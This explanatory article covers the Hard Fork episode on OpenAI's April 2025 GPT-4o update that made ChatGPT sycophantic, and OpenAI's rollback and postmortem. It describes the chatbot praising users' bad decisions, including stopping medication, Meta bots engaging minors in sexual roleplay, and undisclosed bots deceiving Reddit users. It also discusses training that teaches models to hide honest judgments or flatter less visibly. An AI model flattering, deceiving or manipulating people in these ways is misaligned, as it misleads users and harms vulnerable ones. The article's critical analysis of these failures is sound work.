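# Hard Fork on ChatGPT's sycophantic GPT-4o update and its rollback (2025)

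## The episode and the week it covered

The journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton host *Hard Fork*, a weekly New York Times podcast about technology. On Friday 2 May 2025 the Times released *The Dangers of A.I. Flattery + Kevin Meets the Orb + Group Chat Chat*, an episode of 67 minutes and 24 seconds. Its first segment covers an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

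Only the first segment is about chatbots that flatter. The hosts discuss the ChatGPT update alongside two other stories from that week: a Wall Street Journal investigation of sexual roleplay between Meta's chatbots and minors, and an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran unlabelled AI accounts on Reddit. Roose then reports from a launch event for World, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb so that they can prove online that they are human. The Orb is relevant here only because Roose's visit to it establishes the day of the recording. In the closing segment, "Group Chat Chat", PJ Vogt of the podcast *Search Engine* joins the hosts to trade stories from their group chats, and flattery comes up again briefly.

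Roose is a technology columnist at the Times, and Newton writes the newsletter Platformer, according to Longform, a podcast that interviewed them both. Before they turn to OpenAI, Newton discloses two conflicts of interest. The New York Times Company is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over copyright (both companies deny the claims), and Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. Roose also mentions, though only in banter, that he is writing a book about the race to build artificial general intelligence. A listener could reasonably suspect the hosts of bias against OpenAI. That matters little for the events of the week, since OpenAI had publicly admitted the fault before they recorded, but it matters more for what they say about the company's motives.

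### GPT-4o, sycophancy and user ratings

GPT-4o was the language model most people used in ChatGPT in spring 2025. OpenAI launched it in May 2024. The company had stronger models by the following April, but GPT-4o was still the default, including for free users, and OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o as it changed the model. By its own count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the launch, and users of the default received each new version automatically. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

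Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI models to adjust their responses to fit users' views, so that flattery can take priority over accuracy. A chatbot is sycophantic when it gives empty compliments, and also when it agrees with a false belief or validates a bad decision at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Users called this "glazing", a slang word that Altman picked up. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, include an instruction not to be sycophantic.

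A chatbot can become sycophantic through its training. OpenAI described the training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its long postmortem published on 2 May. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI combines several sources of scores, called reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

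Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers are evidence of what they like. These ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to warm praise for a business plan has not yet tried the plan. If such ratings count for too much in training, the model can drift towards answers that please users on first reading.

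### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release notes, the company promised better judgment about when to save memories of a user, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's responses meant to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Altman posted a much shorter announcement on X that Friday, saying the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (reproduced in Neowin, 2025). BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* complained that he had not explained how or why.

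The problem became apparent almost immediately. The Decoder (2025) reported on Saturday 26 April that Altman had already conceded that the model "glazes too much" and had promised a fix. On the podcast, Roose dates the start of OpenAI's response to Sunday, at least a day after that admission. Meanwhile, users were posting screenshots of their conversations. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison shared a favourite from Reddit, in which someone had proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". According to the poster, ChatGPT called the idea genius and recommended investing 30,000 dollars in it.

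Complaints of this kind predated the April update. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Reddit users had written of a "praise bias" at the start of the year and had found it impossible to get critical feedback out of ChatGPT. Altman's fuller admission, on Sunday 27 April, is consistent with this because he referred to more than one update. He wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though with some very good parts, and he promised fixes that day and during the week. OpenAI's release notes list the previous GPT-4o update under 27 March. If Altman also had that one in mind, withdrawing the April update would remove only part of what he was apologising for.

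OpenAI made the quickest fix late on Sunday night, when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the model receives before every conversation. Rewriting it takes minutes and doesn't change the trained model, so a company can change a chatbot's manner overnight, within limits.

OpenAI did not publish the two versions of the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared them with the help of a user known for extracting such prompts. In the old version, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference, and added: "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the new one, it told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

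OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the sycophancy, according to a correction Willison later added. The correction also said that other observers reported the line had been in the prompt for much longer, and that the new wording was a stopgap while the company replaced the model. Willison had at first blamed the line, as Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI seemed to when he announced the patch. McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. The correction is more convincing than McLaughlin's first account because OpenAI went on to withdraw the model itself, which it would not have needed to do if the prompt had been at fault.

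There is also reason to doubt that a prompt could fix the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2025) of Fortune that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Adler was conjecturing about how models learn and had no measurements of this patch. Still, the blatant praise in the screenshots is the easiest kind to suppress, and a chatbot that drops it may keep agreeing too readily in ways that are harder to see.

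OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. On Tuesday 29 April Altman wrote that free users were back on an earlier version and that paying users would follow. That evening OpenAI published its first explanation.

Roose's on-air summary covers the Friday announcement, Altman's Sunday post, and the rollback and explanation on Tuesday. He leaves out the system-prompt patch, although McLaughlin and Willison had both written about it by then. According to OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, the rollout had begun on Thursday and the rollback on Monday.

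### The 29 April post

The explanation available to the hosts was OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post of a few hundred words. The company wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective. It said it shapes behaviour by starting from the principles in the Model Spec and teaching models to apply them, using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this update, it said, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

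In its 29 April post, OpenAI did not say outright that the short-term feedback it mentioned was the thumbs ratings. Most readers, like the hosts, inferred this because the post's statements about the two were close together. This limited inference was sound, and OpenAI later confirmed in its postmortem that the April update had added a reward signal based on those ratings, among several other changes. But from the 29 April post alone, nobody outside the company could tell what had changed in training, how much weight the ratings had received, or what tests the update had passed before release.

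OpenAI was more forthcoming about remedies, most of which were still plans:

- It would change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- It would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and add guardrails for honesty and transparency.
- More users would be able to test models and comment on them before release, and the company would widen its own evaluations.
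- Users would get more control, including a choice of several default personalities and a way to correct the chatbot during a conversation. Until then OpenAI pointed them to custom instructions, the setting in which a user writes standing directions for how ChatGPT should answer.

It also spoke of finding ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the default behaviour, without saying what form that might take.

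These promises address more than one fault. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would address the cause OpenAI had named, if the company can find a way to measure it, but its post did not include one. Offering a choice of personalities addresses a different complaint, that one manner cannot suit 500 million people. That choice would not by itself stop a chatbot from endorsing a bad idea, and a user who likes flattery could presumably choose more of it.

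On 30 April, Willison called the post "relatively thin". He found it more notable that OpenAI had published it on its news site at all, which he took as a sign of how big the story had become. TechRadar reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit after the post came out.

### When the hosts recorded

The World segment indicates that the episode was recorded on Thursday 1 May 2025. Roose tells Newton that he went to the World event "last night", which Newton describes as Wednesday evening in San Francisco. Weiss (2025), in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*, reported that World announced its American launch on Wednesday 30 April, and a photo caption in Birchall (2026), in *How to save the internet*, places the event at the Fort Mason Center on the same date. Roose's Times column, *Sam Altman's Start-Up Launches Eye-Scanning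 Crypto Orbs in the U.S.*, also dates his visit to "Wednesday night".

So the hosts recorded the World segment on Thursday 1 May. They discussed flattery no later than that day, because during the World segment Roose refers to the Reddit experiment as something "we just talked about". OpenAI's postmortem is dated Friday 2 May, so when Roose and Newton explained why ChatGPT had begun to flatter people, they had only Altman's posts, users' screenshots and the short text of 29 April. They had to fill in the rest from what they already knew about the industry.

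## What Roose and Newton argued

Early in the segment, Roose distinguished the week's worry from the show's usual ones. He and Newton had often talked with guests about people using AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, but this time the question was what happens if chatbots are "so nice that it becomes pernicious". Newton conceded that flattery doesn't sound dangerous at first, but said a week of reading had convinced them both that it was.

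According to The New York Times' transcript, Roose asked the updated ChatGPT whether he was one of the smartest, most interesting humans alive, and it placed him "among the most intellectually vibrant and broadly interesting people" it had dealt with. Newton added two examples from other users. One wrote that they had stopped their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them and honoured their journey. The other, misspelling nearly every word, asked what their IQ was and how many people they were "gooder than at thinking". ChatGPT ranked this person above at least 90 to 95 percent of people in strategic and leadership thinking.

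The medication case matters most because the user had announced a medical decision, and praise for it could help keep someone off a drug they need, whereas Roose and the IQ questioner were looking for compliments. The examples can't show how often ChatGPT answered this way, since people tend to share the most absurd replies.

Roose then read out the gist of OpenAI's 29 April post and asked Newton to explain it in plain English. Newton said that companies use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to learn what people like, and that people like flattery. He said that in blind tests most people prefer the model that praises them "out of nowhere". He concluded that every AI company, not only OpenAI, has a powerful incentive to build such models. He thought the praise was probably harmless in most cases but could also encourage people to follow their worst impulses.

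Roose called the update an early example of "engagement hacking", in which a company makes its chatbot flattering so that people return more often and talk to it about more things. He could "totally imagine" flattery winning OpenAI's A/B tests, which give some users a new version and others the old one. This was a guess, though OpenAI's postmortem soon confirmed that users in its tests had liked the update. Roose's explanation concerns how much people use the chatbot, whereas Newton's concerns whether they say they like its answers. The 29 April post supported Newton's better, because it mentioned ratings and short-term feedback but no attempt to increase usage.

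### Do most people prefer flattery?

Newton cited no test on the podcast, but he had given some evidence earlier that week in *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*, a column published on 29 April in his newsletter, Platformer. He wrote that "users mostly prefer flattery" and pointed to a 2023 paper from Anthropic. He also mentioned Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had been caught gaming the site's rankings, and Newton reported one theory that the company had tuned its model to flatter voters. A theory about one company's tactics doesn't show what most voters want, so his claim rests mainly on the Anthropic paper.

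*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also often dropped correct answers when the user disagreed without giving a reason and asked, "Are you sure?" This supports Newton's statement that models generally tend towards sycophancy. The researchers also examined, in two ways, whether users prefer sycophancy.

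First, they took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd-workers had already compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature changes the probability that a person picks an answer. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views and was otherwise equal to its rival would win at most about 56 comparisons in 100.

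The second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers did not hold these beliefs, so the experiment tested whether people can recognise a convincing falsehood more than whether they enjoy being agreed with.

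In the paper, Anthropic's preference model, an automated scorer used in training, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare contradiction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95 percent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer.

So the paper does not show that a majority of people prefer a flattering model. It also mostly concerns agreement with beliefs, whereas Newton was talking about unprompted praise. Later work on Chatbot Arena votes found a similar tilt toward agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report that the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4 percent of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8 percent, and equally agreeable in the rest.

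Newton's argument about incentives can hold even if people don't prefer flattering answers most of the time. If those answers score even slightly higher on average, a company that trains hard on the scores may end up with a more flattering model. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training had probably contributed.

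### Meta's chatbots and the comparison with social media

Newton thought flattery became "particularly scary" with children, which led the hosts to discuss Meta. In the Wall Street Journal article *Meta's Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users*, Horwitz (2025) had reported that Meta let its chatbots engage in "romantic role-play", and that staff in several departments had warned that the company was not protecting minors from sexually explicit conversations. Meta had paid celebrities, including Kristen Bell and John Cena, to use their voices and had assured them that it would keep their voices out of such conversations, but the Journal found that it had not.

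Meta did not deny the behaviour but called the Journal's testing "manufactured", according to Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things sexual*. Newton said Meta had told him that such cases were very rare and that it had added protections for minors shortly before the article appeared. Roose was most bothered by the Journal's account of executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, arguing for looser limits. The Journal wrote, as quoted by 404 Media, that Zuckerberg had wanted the bots "as engaging as possible". Roose also suggested that usage figures had influenced the executives, but this was his own inference. The case against Meta grew stronger that August, when Horwitz reported for Reuters that the company's internal rules had let bots hold "sensual" chats with children. A later letter published by the U.S. Senate accused Meta of leaving those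 rules in place until Reuters exposed them.

Newton also played a clip from Zuckerberg's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15, and that AI would probably not replace in-person relationships. Newton agreed that bots could help with loneliness, but he heard Zuckerberg "telling us explicitly" that he saw a market for about 12 digital friends per lonely American. Newton got the 12 by subtracting three from 15. Zuckerberg was less explicit, although elsewhere in the interview he looked forward to an always-on video chat with an AI.

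A passage the hosts did not play bears more directly on their argument. Zuckerberg told Patel that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable, usually "they're right and you're wrong". If so, a company should trust what users choose and count a thumbs-up for a compliment like any other. Patel objected that TikTok's users might not say they were happy with the time they spend on it. The hosts' argument depends on that objection, because it assumes that what people choose in the moment can differ from what they would endorse later.

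They cited social media as evidence of such a gap. Roose recalled that social networks began by connecting people with friends and family, then shifted towards influencers and attention-grabbing short videos as the companies pursued engagement. He feared that the same kind of people, including Zuckerberg himself, would now tune chatbots for millions or billions of users. Newton predicted that a companion that texts people all day and agrees with everything they say would make worries about screen time "look quaint".

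In his column, Newton explained why he expected chatbots to have a stronger hold on users than Instagram and TikTok. Those apps mostly choose among other people's posts and have limited signals about what a user wants. A chatbot asks about the user's life, remembers some of the answers, and can tailor its replies to the user. This is a reasonable concern, but neither host offered data on how much time people spent with flattering chatbots or whether they regretted it.

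### The Reddit experiment

Roose brought in the third story because it involved people who did not know they were talking to a machine. He had read in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that University of Zurich researchers had put undisclosed bots into r/changemyview, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The bots made more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as a rape survivor or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some tailored their arguments to a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second AI model had guessed from the user's past posts.

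Both hosts condemned the ethics of the experiment, but Roose found its result more interesting. He said the bots were substantially more persuasive than humans. Newton explained that forum users award a point called a delta to anyone who changes their mind, and that the bots had earned more than 130. The Decoder reported that the personalised bots performed best, with a success rate of 18 percent.

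The result came from a draft that the researchers released anonymously and then decided not to publish formally. It also doesn't isolate the AI's skill, because a human who pretended to be a rape survivor after studying the other person's posting history might also persuade more people than an honest commenter would. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), in which other researchers analyzed 1,532 released comments, treats the bots' claimed identities as one of their persuasive tactics. The forum's users had also asked to have their views challenged, which makes them an unusual audience.

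At first the university stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). By the time the hosts recorded, the university had said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

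### One problem or several

When Roose asked for one sentence to tie the stories together, Newton answered that AIs are getting more persuasive and are learning to manipulate human behaviour. He said flattery is one method and finding the argument most likely to change someone's mind is another.

This formula is too broad. A flattering chatbot makes users more confident in opinions they already hold, whereas the Reddit bots argued against opinions that users had stated. The causes also differ. OpenAI described its update as a training mistake, Meta's executives had reportedly chosen looser limits, and the Zurich researchers set out to persuade people. A rule that bots must identify themselves would have stopped the Reddit experiment, but it would not have fixed ChatGPT, whose users already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The remedies can even conflict, because a chatbot that stops flattering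 people must sometimes try to change their minds.

Flattery and companionship are more closely related to each other. In both cases a company can gain by giving people what they enjoy at the moment, whether or not it is good for them, and the hosts' comparison with social media applies to both. The Reddit story is better read as a separate warning about people with a motive using a persuasive model covertly. Newton partly acknowledged this when he called it "the flip side" of the other two.

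### Who was alarmed, and why

Roose had seen two groups start to panic that week. The first worried about mental health and children's safety, and feared that chatbots would manipulate young people or turn sexual with them. On 29 April, senators wrote to Zuckerberg that the Journal's report had "appalled" them (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The second group was AI safety researchers, who study whether AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend. Roose said they saw an early warning that companies were optimising for attention and revenue, and that training might be teaching models to deceive people. Newton considered deception the more worrisome issue, and his column explains, as Roose did not, how flattery could lead to it. He wrote that when users reward compliments and mark down criticism, they teach models "to conceal their honest observations", which could make later, more powerful models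 harder to align or even to understand.

The mechanism is plausible. Users rate the answer they see, so a model that can detect the flaw in a business plan gets no reward for mentioning it if users dislike hearing about it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap between what assistants could identify and what they said in a simple test. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis while naming the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the error. This shows that a model can fail to use information it reports correctly when asked, but not that it holds an honest opinion and hides it on purpose, as the word "conceal" and the hosts' description of ChatGPT's compliments as lies both suggest.

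Platformer also covers something the episode leaves out almost entirely, which is what might hold companies back. Newton named three restraints:

- Excessive flattery causes bad publicity, as Meta and OpenAI had both just learned.
- A chatbot that always agrees is less useful, so its users may leave for a competitor.
- Companies could build models that judge what support a person needs, and that flatter someone after a bad day but send someone who believes he is Jesus to a professional.

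He doubted that these restraints would be enough, because companies were chasing short-term wins. He quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had observed that recommendation algorithms tend to be more short-sighted than even shareholders' interests would require. The first two also depend on people noticing the flattery. Publicity worked within days in April because the praise was ridiculous, but it would work less well against a chatbot that agreed a little too often. The third is a technical ability that a company would still have to want to use.

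### The advice to rewrite custom instructions

Newton advised listeners to edit the custom instructions of whichever chatbot they use. He had already written in his own that he was a journalist and wanted sources for every claim, and he was now adding that the chatbot should tell him the truth and not "gas me up for no reason". He hoped this would give him a more honest experience, "at least in this period of chatbots". Roose agreed and added that people should be extra sceptical on social media.

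The advice is easy to follow and can plausibly reduce unprompted praise, which is a matter of style. But it does not change the trained model, so the model may just flatter less obviously, a weakness Steven Adler also saw in OpenAI's own prompt fix. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with their automated scorer by adding an explicit request for truthful answers. The scorer then chose fewer sycophantic answers, but it still fell well short of an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

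Other text that a user writes in the box may also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. They did not test profiles that also contained an instruction not to flatter, so Newton's version might still work better. But a user who wants candour has some reason to leave out the profile.

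The larger limit is that the people who most need the advice may not follow it. A podcast listener who already distrusts flattery can write such an instruction in a minute. The user who had stopped taking medication was pleased with the decision and had little reason to ask for criticism, and a teenager attached to a companion bot may not want it to change. Building Humane Tech's *How a world of companion bots could erode our conscience*, a response by a regular listener who builds AI products, calls the advice worth trying but argues that the work "can't be left to users alone". Custom instructions also don't affect bots that someone else controls. For those, the hosts offered only Roose's advice to be sceptical.

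## How the update was trained, tested and released

Custom instructions could not undo the change OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in training. The company explained its mistake in a postmortem on 2 May, which was much longer than its first post. Willison (2025), who had called the first post thin, was delighted with the second. He compared it to a good report on a service outage, though this one covered a fault in a chatbot's personality.

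Several awkward details that OpenAI left out of the postmortem emerged that November. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

### How a new reward signal can favour flattery

OpenAI assembles a major update from many small changes to the training process. Staff often test these separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for launch. Each update involves a new round of training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers and continues with reinforcement learning on several reward signals.

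The signals can disagree, so OpenAI has to decide how much each one counts. OpenAI wrote that the signals it chooses and their relative weights shape the trained model's behavior, and that each signal "has its quirks".

The April update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how heavily it weighted the ratings.

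An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the candid answer wins. Now suppose the developer gives the primary signal a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3:

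- Candid answer: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- Flattering answer: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

The primary signal still prefers candour and still carries most of the weight, but the training now favours flattery.

With these numbers, the flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once the thumbs signal has more than about 29 percent of the weight. This may help explain why each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Two signals that both favoured flattery this much, each with a weight of 0.15, would together put the flattering answer ahead, though neither would alone. OpenAI named only one new signal, so its changes must have combined in some other way.

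Reinforcement learning can make even a lead of 0.01 matter, because it can act on small differences many times over. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Its theorems show that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers make up a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of all the answers the model could have given before the training. To use invented figures again, if a tenth of the possible answers flatter the user but a third of the high-scoring ones do, training towards high scores will produce more flattery. The theorems may not apply exactly to the April update, because the paper analyses rewards learned from comparisons between answers, whereas OpenAI used ratings of single answers.

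OpenAI called its diagnosis of the cause an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly, and it did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Joanne Jang said in answers on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback.

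The Times reported more bluntly that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own account puts more of the blame on other causes. The two accounts are compatible if the thumbs signal was the largest of several causes.

### The checks before release

OpenAI's postmortem describes four main kinds of checks on a new version of GPT-4o. The April results below also come from the postmortem, except the safety result, which comes from the Times.

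| Check | What OpenAI looks at | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
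| Vibe check | How the model feels to staff who know the Model Spec well | "Slightly off", according to some testers |

A flattering chatbot can easily pass the first two checks, because flattery need not make it worse at mathematics and the person it misleads is an ordinary user, not an attacker. The A/B test was likely to favour such a model because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs ratings, which had also been used to train it. A model that had learned to win approval would score better on them whether or not its advice had improved. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

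None of the release checks measured sycophancy directly. The Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as chatbots mirroring their users and users becoming emotionally reliant on them, but it had not made that work part of the release process.

Such a test was feasible. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the Times, and Georgetown Law pointed to two public sets of test questions. The Model Spec says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a tester can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the facts change.

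A test of this kind might not have stopped the update. On 8 May 2025, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown. He thought OpenAI should definitely have had them, but called their absence "only part of the story". A model could give everyone the same facts and still tell each user that they are a genius. To catch the April behaviour, OpenAI would also have needed to measure unearned praise and support for bad decisions, and to decide beforehand how much of either should block a release.

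### HH and the decision to release it

According to the Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. The version that did best became known inside OpenAI as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had said in its postmortem that A/B tests track usage patterns, but had not said what those patterns showed for this update.

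The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran the vibe check. One member told the Times that HH had felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with the postmortem, in which OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a formal objection. Still, OpenAI's wording suggests that its testers were only vaguely uneasy, while the employees describe a team that had identified the fault.

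OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' judgment and launched HH because the users who had tried it responded well. A week later it described this as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The public reaction was very different from the A/B test results. This may be because people in a trial mostly see compliments addressed to them, which can seem deserved. On social media, people could compare screenshots and see ChatGPT praising everyone, including a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that it "has potential". Many users may also have continued to like HH. The Times attributes the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither it nor OpenAI gives figures for what the rest thought.

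### The return to GG

OpenAI decided that Sunday to go back to its late-March version, known internally as GG. On Monday the ChatGPT teams met in an impromptu war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Turley recalled thinking that they needed to solve the problem "frickin' quickly."

OpenAI told the public that the earlier version, GG, gave "more balanced responses". That may have been true compared with HH, but the Times counts GG among "the last couple of" updates whose sycophancy Altman was apologising for. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some of it.

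The decision is revealing because OpenAI made it after the scandal, when nobody at the company could have overlooked sycophancy. It had an older and presumably less flattering model available, but judged that ChatGPT would lose too many capabilities if it switched. That may have been reasonable, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT for study and work. But OpenAI didn't mention the trade-off in its postmortem, and a user who read it would have had little reason to think the restored model still flattered too much.

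### A failure of measurement or a product of growth targets

Roose's guess about the A/B tests held up well. HH won, and its users were more likely to return each day.

The result does not prove that flattery brought people back. OpenAI had also designed the update to improve science, coding and memory, and those improvements could have brought people back too. The Times does not report a trial in which OpenAI changed only the amount of praise.

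Roose also called the update "engagement hacking", which he said AI companies were "starting to experiment with", according to The New York Times' transcript. This implies that OpenAI deliberately used flattery to increase usage, and the evidence for that is weaker. Neither the postmortem nor the Times says that OpenAI trained the model with users' daily returns as a reward signal. Those returns mattered later, when OpenAI chose among finished candidates. Choosing the version that people return to most can still unintentionally favour flattery, and a company that chooses this way with every update could end up with a much more flattering chatbot.

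OpenAI presents the episode as a failure of measurement, and several facts support this. The company had told its models not to be sycophantic, its existing tests looked good, and it had no number to weigh against them. It also withdrew HH within days, even though HH had brought people back more often. A company that cared only about usage would have had a reason to wait out the complaints, though it would also have had to consider the damage to its reputation.

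OpenAI's measurements reflected what it valued. Turley told the Times that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. OpenAI had a well-developed way to measure this, but no release test for whether the model flattered users. A competitor had built such a test three years earlier. Lambert (2025) likewise argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem".

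A Georgetown Law paper, whose writers include former technology officials from American consumer protection and antitrust agencies, adds that OpenAI had lost much of its safety staff over the previous year. It also cites a Financial Times report that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. This background is relevant, but it doesn't connect those cuts to HH. More time for the same tests might not have helped, because OpenAI's safety evaluations did not test for sycophancy.

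OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since people tend to abandon a tool that doesn't help them. But the return rate has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because it counts a student who comes back for clear explanations of calculus the same as a lonely person who comes back for praise.

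The lack of a sycophancy test explains why the testers had only their impressions to offer, and the importance of ratings and return rates helps explain why OpenAI overrode those impressions. The available evidence shows that the company released the model because users liked it, despite a warning from the people whose job was to judge its manner. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model.

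### Promised changes and tests after the rollback

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would formally treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- It would give more weight to vibe checks and other hands-on testing.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
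- For some updates, it would let volunteers try the model and comment before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this one, it said, because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

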